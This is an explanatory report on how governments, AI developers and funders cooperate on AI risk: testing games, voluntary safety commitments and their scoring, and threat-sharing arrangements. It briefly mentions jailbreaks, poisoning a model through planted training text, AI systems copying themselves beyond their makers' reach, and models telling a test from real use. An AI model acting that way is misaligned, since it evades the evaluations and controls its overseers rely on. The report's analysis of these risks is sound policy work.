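# How governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders cooperate to manage AI risks, and whether it works

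## Why would rivals cooperate on AI risks, and what makes it hard?

Cooperation on AI risk consists of arrangements in which governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders try to prevent harm from advanced AI together. Most of it concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few frontier developers that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these arrangements are laws, but many more are promises, working groups, confidential channels and grants. The parties are often rivals. Companies compete for the same customers, and states, above all the United States and China, see AI as a source of military and economic power.

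### Who takes part, and what each holds

Governments can order a company to stop, and their intelligence agencies know things about hostile states and criminal groups that no company can find out for itself. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. However, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, see a low chance of comprehensive federal measures in the next five to ten years, and advise decision-makers to look at options that need no federal involvement.

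Companies have the models and the usage data, so a developer can see when one account keeps asking for help with malicious code, which a police force normally cannot. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that companies are closest to where the risks start and that governments alone are unlikely to manage those risks in time. Private firms do most of the frontier research, the technology moves faster than the regulatory cycle, and AI mostly affects people in places that the state does not directly control. They want frontier developers and cloud providers to keep a separate risk function, a formal route for passing alarms upwards, and a documented safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to use). They also want large purchasers, investors and insurers to make good risk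 management a condition of doing business. The study draws on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a scenario. It offers informed judgement about what could help but does not measure what has helped.

Philanthropic funders do not need a return on their money, so they can pay for a testing method that every developer may use for free, which a single developer has little reason to finance. They have no models, secrets or power to compel anyone, so their money reduces risk only when companies or governments use what it pays for. Cibralic and colleagues list philanthropies alongside employers, unions and community organisations, and assign them work less directly connected to the models: retraining, local resilience to AI-related shocks, and credible public information.

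### What they are trying to prevent

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a company lets an AI agent tidy its files and the agent deletes the customer records. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot readily stop it, for example because it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach.

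The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, instead groups accidents and loss of control together as "malfunctions" and adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. For understanding cooperation, it is more useful to keep accidents and loss of control separate, because they harm different people. An accident tends to hurt the developer's own customers, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent it. Fraud hurts strangers, while a serious loss of control could hurt everyone, including the developer and its competitors, which gives even bitter rivals a shared interest in preventing it.

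### What they can share

The parties can share four things. *Standards* are agreed ways of doing something, such as what a test for dangerous biological knowledge must include. *Information* covers warnings about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. *Rules* are requirements for members, with consequences for breaking them. *Money* can go into a pooled fund, in which several donors award grants through one selection process. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed international bodies, lists seven models, including scientific consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement of restrictions and emergency response. Most of these models combine two or more of the four. For example, an enforcement body needs rules, a standard to judge by and information about who is breaking the rules.

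Joint safety research may advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). For example, a detailed account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards helps both defenders and future attackers. The paper identifies verification methods and shared protocols as areas that may suit cooperation between rivals.

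The arrangements for cooperation are recent. In 2023 leading developers founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and that November Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits, with later ones in Seoul, Paris and India. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, signed the first formal partnership of its kind, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have since signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as CFG's *AI preparedness* notes. In the summer of 2026 the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In July over 1,300 employees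 of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September, and other company leaders backed it. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares to the US regulator of brokers. The companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

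### The testing game

Many people in the AI industry want more caution, and the usual explanation for why companies don't exercise it is a collective-action problem. Everyone gains if all companies hold back, but each gains more by pressing ahead while the others hold back. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from RAND in the 1950s, which RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) applies to the contest between the United States and China.

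Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and must choose whether to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing takes time, so a rival that skips it gets to market first. The payoffs in the table below are made up for illustration, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A gains 1 by skipping in both cases, so it skips whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. This happens even if neither is reckless or badly informed. Promising to test doesn't change the result, because the payoffs stay the same unless breaking the promise has its own penalty, such as lost customers.

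Now add an inspector. Call the chance of detecting a skipped test *p* and the penalty *F*. Skipping still gains 1, but it costs *p* × *F* on average, so testing becomes the better choice once

*p* × *F* > 1.

Whether a fine deters developers from skipping tests depends on how often they get caught as well as on its size. If the penalty is 5 and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty for skipping is 1.5, so the developer tests. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, and the developer skips. The break-even point is 20%, where the expected penalty is 1. At 10% detection, the penalty would have to be above 10 to make the developer test.

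Repeated releases can deter cheating in place of the fine. Suppose each developer tests its models for as long as it believes the other does, and stops for good once it learns otherwise. A developer that secretly skips testing gets 4 per release instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 1 per release after that. If it values each release at 70% of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off when the rival finds out after one, two or three releases, but better off when the rival takes four or more.

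Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the same conclusion in a much richer model. They note that AI companies have internal models ahead of those they sell, and consider what happens if a company's rival sees its real capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking away from cooperation more attractive, because the company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their analysis, openness about internal models therefore helps enforce cooperation.

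*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in every round: 2.4 against 1 if the opponent played safe, and 2 against 0.6 if not. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, subject to a risk of a setback. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. Unlike the testing game, this game did not reward joint caution within the rounds, since two unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two safe players only 1. The only danger was the setback at the end. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about pressure in a race than about whether companies can keep an agreement that benefits them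 both.

### When self-interest is enough

If skipping safety precautions could cause a disaster that ruins the rival who skipped them too, that risk discourages skipping without anyone having to enforce a penalty. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The question is how large the risk must be for rivals to cooperate.

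The most exact answer comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed. Safety, which can mean safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than the firms' full speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader stops to let safety catch up, while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so two firms that would be better off pacing can remain stuck in a race because each expects the other to race.

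Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing when

*effective hazard* ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*).

The effective hazard is the steady rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is in the model, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed. For example, if safety moves at half of full speed and joint racing raises profits by 4% a year, pacing is better for both firms once the effective hazard of racing reaches 2% a year. That is not a high threshold for anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously. Above it, both firms would prefer to pace together, but they may still race. Faster safety research helps, but in the model even safety progress close to full speed does not eliminate racing as a possible outcome.

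The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Restraint would be easier if they also gave weight to other people's losses. The model leaves out much malicious use. Fraud against strangers, for example, does not end any firm's profits, so the developer has no comparable motive to slow down.

Analysts disagree about when restraint is rational for rival states. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both powers. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that it is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. They can both be right if the two countries are in what *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls a trust game, where each prefers a joint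 pause to a joint race but fears pausing alone. In that case, good information about the other side may be enough for them to cooperate. The same paper describes a worse case, which it expects when the two states are nearly level, in which each fears a rival's head start more than the catastrophe. Reassurance is then not enough, and cooperation requires someone to change the payoffs.

No global authority can do that for the two powers, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists as one of four barriers to enforcement. Developers can also train and copy models covertly, people may not know which capabilities are dangerous until they exist, and the reward for defecting is greatest when everyone else has held back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, says verification may be crucial to reaching any agreement at all. Two companies in one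 country can cooperate more easily because a government can inspect and fine them both.

Another objection to rivals agreeing to slow down is that the agreement could benefit them without making anyone else safer. The payoff table counts only the two developers, not customers or would-be competitors, and an agreement between leading firms to hold back can look much like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

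### Compliance, coverage and effect

An arrangement of this kind works only if members keep the rule (*compliance*), the rule reaches everyone who matters (*coverage*), and harm falls as a result (*effect*). In the testing game, A and B might comply fully by testing every model they release, while a third developer abroad releases an untested open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Coverage would then have failed, and the arrangement might not reduce harm at all.

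Evidence on compliance is by far the most common kind, mainly because it is easy to gather. A promise to publish a document can be checked by looking for the document. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies set out which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Judging an arrangement's effect requires both a count of the harm and an estimate of what the harm would have been without the arrangement. Even the count is poor for AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate imagery because, although these harms are well documented, Bengio and colleagues find only limited systematic data on their frequency and severity. With rare catastrophes, there may be nothing to count, and years without one could be due to either good safeguards or luck.

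An agreement can fail to reduce risk even when everyone complies with it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a theoretical study of attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, Sytsma (2026) concludes that such controls can weaken even if the policy doesn't change. Measures that make a capability harder to acquire change the decisions of people who were nearly undecided about acquiring it. Sytsma expects export controls and similar tools to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, though they may not contain it permanently, and thinks that in the long run controlling the models will matter less than controlling whatever else a person needs to do harm with them.

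## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. AI companies have made two main sets of these commitments to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and the other at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They have kept them only in part. On average, signatories could show public evidence for about half of what they promised the White House, and most of the big American developers published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. But few of those frameworks contain limits that an outsider could check, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped what was probably the most important pledge, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

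### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

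1. have both their own staff and outsiders probe new models for dangers (red-teaming)
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, against theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
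7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises took effect immediately but set no deadline for showing results. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could release new models without having to test them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September text instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and no way to check compliance. The commitments stayed in place when the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive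 order on AI.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024, are narrower and more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from North America, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

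In its framework, each company had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could change their approach later if they published the change and their reasons. The Seoul text has no penalty either, and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that is about to cross one can change it.

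There was already some reason to doubt the companies when they signed. At the British summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute access for this testing.

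### The White House promises: about half, on public evidence

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the original text. They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores, using evidence up to the end of 2024 and only what the company had published about itself. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

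The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

One indicator is whether a company has included its AI systems in its existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Adobe earned the point by extending its bounty to its image generator, Firefly, and to its system for labelling where an image came from. Salesforce counted its bounty programme aimed at AI-powered cyber threats as keeping its promise, but it did not earn the point because it had not specified that the programme covered its own AI systems.

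The rubric for this commitment is stricter than the promise itself. The companies promised either to set up new bounties for AI or to add AI to their existing ones. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so Adobe got 50% on a commitment it had arguably kept in full. The average score for this commitment is 34% by their count, but eight of the 16 companies kept it if either option is enough.

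Companies did best on marking AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92%. Eight of the 16 don't make models that generate audio or images and got full marks by default, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 showed no evidence. The average for this was 17% if Palantir, which does not appear to develop frontier models, is given zero, and 23% if it gets full marks by default.

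Some indicators were very easy to meet. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to market them, and every company had joined a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed their models for all the dangers on the White House's list.

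The main limit of these scores is that they cover only public conduct. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient published evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they detect spies among their staff. The low marks for protecting model weights are therefore weak evidence of poor security. The low marks for bug bounties are more telling, because people need to know about a bounty to submit reports. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about the commitments in 2024, six replied. As in the scores, its reporter found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and outside reporting.

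Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance is companies continuing what they already did.

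### The Seoul promises: published, but vague

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. The twelve include most of the original Seoul signatories, as well as Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which joined later. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

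Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- how the company identifies risks
- how it decides what level of risk is acceptable
- what it will do to reduce risks
- who inside the company decides, and who checks them

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

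These scores measure how much the companies promised and how firmly, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic broke two-thirds of its promises. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Still, a company that copied the best existing passage on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

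Vague wording is one of the main reasons for the low marks. Under the scoring rules, "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". A company that says it "may" notify the police hasn't broken its promise if it doesn't, and "aim to" has the same problem. On sharing information with governments and peers, Anthropic scored 90% for promising to notify a US government body if a model needs more than its baseline protections. Google DeepMind, which only aims to tell "appropriate government authorities", scored 50%.

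Two companies rewrote their frameworks while the grading was under way, and both lost points for it. Google DeepMind wrote in the second version of its framework that it *will* update its safety case as testing and new threats require, but in the third version it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI promised in its February 2025 draft to alert law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but changed this to "may notify" in the final version that August.

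xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released its model Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above those thresholds, and the final framework a month later no longer included them. It had released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, despite its commitment to share such results. This is about as clear a case of a company not keeping its word as the public record offers.

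Most frameworks are also too vague to meet what the companies agreed to in Seoul. The companies accepted that someone should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, though they did not promise numerical thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for measurable capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Scores were little better for the promise to stop if safety measures fall short. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored at least 50%, and xAI's commitment is that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

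### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's May 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, in which case it would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause. Unlike the second version, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk to what competitors' models already pose. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so an unacceptable model could become acceptable once a rival released something comparable.

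In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said that they would support a pause or want the option of one, but none has offered to pause first. Their condition is that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

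Conditions like these can be reasonably defended. In the testing game, a developer does worst when it tests and its rival doesn't, and over many releases cooperation depends on each being ready to stop testing if the other does. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But conditional cooperation works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and these clauses mostly leave each company to judge its rivals for itself. If company A relaxes its safeguards because company B seems to have done so, B can then use A's decision to justify relaxing its own, and both can end up with weaker safeguards without breaking a promise.

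The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table below shows the institute's grades for safety frameworks beside the two earlier sets of scores. The columns measure different things, so only the order of companies within each is comparable.

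| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Safety framework grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | did not sign | none published | D- |
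| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead every column, which is some evidence that the graders are measuring real differences between companies. But the index is a poor measure of compliance, since only one of its 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that several of the reviewers are known for serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. That may be a fair complaint about the overall grade, but it does not explain why Mistral, which signed in Seoul, had no framework for Stelling and colleagues to grade. Zhipu still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

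### Publicity, or a first draft of the law?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without assuming that the promises ever constrained anyone. On this view, the companies got a White House announcement and goodwill, then did what was easy or good for sales, such as describing their models' abilities. When the pledge to pause began to look burdensome, they rewrote it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of serious action when nothing has changed. The Future of Life Institute calls companies' stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what they do.

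That account fits the evidence on pausing quite well but is too sweeping for the rest. Watermarking costs money and earns little, yet most of the companies that needed it adopted it. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading developers have also held back products, judging some of their 2026 systems too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The institute's main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Fear of lawsuits or government action may explain such restraint just as well as any promise does, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

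The main reply to sceptics is that the promises gave later lawmakers a baseline. The Biden administration presented its commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected that they might become a framework for future government action. Something like this has happened in the European Union, whose code of practice requires signatories to submit a safety framework, and in California, which requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The White House left outside checks out of the 2023 commitments, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

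It is hard to say how much the promises contributed to this. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the summit spread an existing practice, and legislators might have taken it up anyway. But legislators can more easily require a document that a dozen companies already produce, because it is harder for the companies to call it impractical.

If a state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, however, the developer has a new reason to write "may" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear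 statement of who decides.

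## How do companies and governments warn each other about threats?

Six leading developers warn each other through a confidential agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. They warn governments separately, through bilateral channels and formal reports. The Forum says the agreement has made its members' models safer, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge by how much. Two incidents in 2026 exposed a different weakness, because the developers were slow to notice what their own AI had done and the people it affected had no part in the agreement.

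### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer discovers a trick that makes its model write malicious code. Telling other developers, so that they can check their own models, is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the trick to shut down a hospital's computers, notifying the authorities is incident reporting. Blocking the trick, closing the criminal's account and helping the hospital recover are incident response.

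| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Continuous, ideally before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| **Direction** | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| **Who is involved** | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |
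| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

Sharing is usually voluntary, while a duty to report usually comes from a law or an agreement. The Forum wants to keep the two separate, because a company would have a reason to keep quiet if telling other developers about a weakness automatically obliged it to tell a regulator too. The Forum also wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, because too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. It would leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing.

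This advice is sensible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to report. Regulators and researchers can't count a near miss that stays in a confidential channel. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA then removes the names and publishes many of the reports.

### What the six developers share

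All of the Forum's members signed the agreement in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- *weaknesses* in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- *threats* to models, such as who is trying to gain unauthorised access and how
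- *capabilities of concern*, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The Forum kept the agreement's scope narrow so that the specialists who fix these problems get only the information they need. Ordinary fraud and fake intimate images therefore seem to fall outside it, unless they involve a new jailbreak.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company that learns of a weakness in a rival's model may test its own models for the same flaw, but may not use the information to win the rival's customers. The Forum has built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

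The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May, it said the shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

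Neither account gives the number of warnings, how long they took to arrive or which members sent them, and neither identifies an attack that a warning stopped. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could hold back an embarrassing discovery and no outsider would know. The Forum can't publish a working jailbreak, but it could publish the number of warnings and their delays without helping an attacker much. Until it does, there is only weak evidence that members comply, and almost none about whether sharing reduces harm. The agreement also doesn't cover xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

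A warning is also of limited use if the sender and the recipient disagree about how serious the threat is. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks when it re-released its model Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It covers only jailbreaks that matter for cybersecurity, and combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. This first version is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The main purpose of a common scale is to get different assessors to give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and the Forum is still testing whether they do.

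### How much a shared warning can add

Suppose a criminal uses four AI services to write malicious software, and each independently has a 30% chance of detecting him in any month. The chance that all four miss him is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one detects him is 76%. The chance that all four detect him is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

If the services don't share information, he has a 0.8% chance of losing access to all four in the same month, because each has to detect him separately. If one detection leads all four to close his accounts, the chance rises to 76%, even though none of the services has become better at detection.

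The calculation assumes that each service's chance of detecting him doesn't depend on whether the others do. It also assumes that every service warns the others at once, that they can recognise him under a different name, and that they all act on the warning. Small departures from these assumptions matter a lot:

| Arrangement | Chance that he loses all four services in a month |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.8% |
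| All four share | 76% |
| Three share, and the fourth neither sends nor receives warnings | 20% |
| All four share, but each recipient has only a 50% chance of recognising him | 16% |

If one of the four services doesn't take part, the benefit falls by about three-quarters, because he can carry on there. He could also move to a fifth service, or download an open-weight model that no company can take away from him. If all four services look for the same warning sign, they may all catch him or all miss him. If that always happens, the chance of stopping him is 30% whether they share warnings or not.

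Sharing threat information mostly helps services shut out a malicious user sooner. If closed accounts stay closed, four services that share nothing still have a 61% chance of shutting him out within six months, but he can do a lot of damage in that time.

Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. Suppose an innocent security researcher uses four services, and each has a 1% chance per month of wrongly flagging them. The researcher would almost never lose all four accounts at once if the services acted separately, but the chance rises to about 4% a month if every service automatically closes an account that another has flagged. A service that receives a warning should therefore check the evidence before closing an account.

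### Does AI need its own warning centre?

Other industries have dealt with this problem through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). An ISAC, usually a non-profit, collects warnings from organisations in one sector and passes them on to the rest. The financial sector set up FS-ISAC in 1999. A bank that receives a malicious email can send the details to the centre without revealing its name to other members. Analysts examine the report, add what they know from other cases and send it out with a colour label showing how widely recipients may share it. Another bank can then block the same sender before the attack reaches its staff.

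In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security would run the center to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure such as power and water. The department would create it with the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that seven months later, a senior official at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

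Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a different kind of AI-ISAC, through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. They worry about attackers who secretly alter a model, for instance by planting text in public code that developers later use for training. They report that a security researcher did this to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. A company that finds such text may not be able to tell whether it is a prank or a foreign operation, but an intelligence agency that receives reports from several companies is more likely to work it out.

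For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell AI security services, though sharing would benefit those firms less directly than several other items on the list. The ranking supports improving how information is shared, but it doesn't settle whether that requires a new institution.

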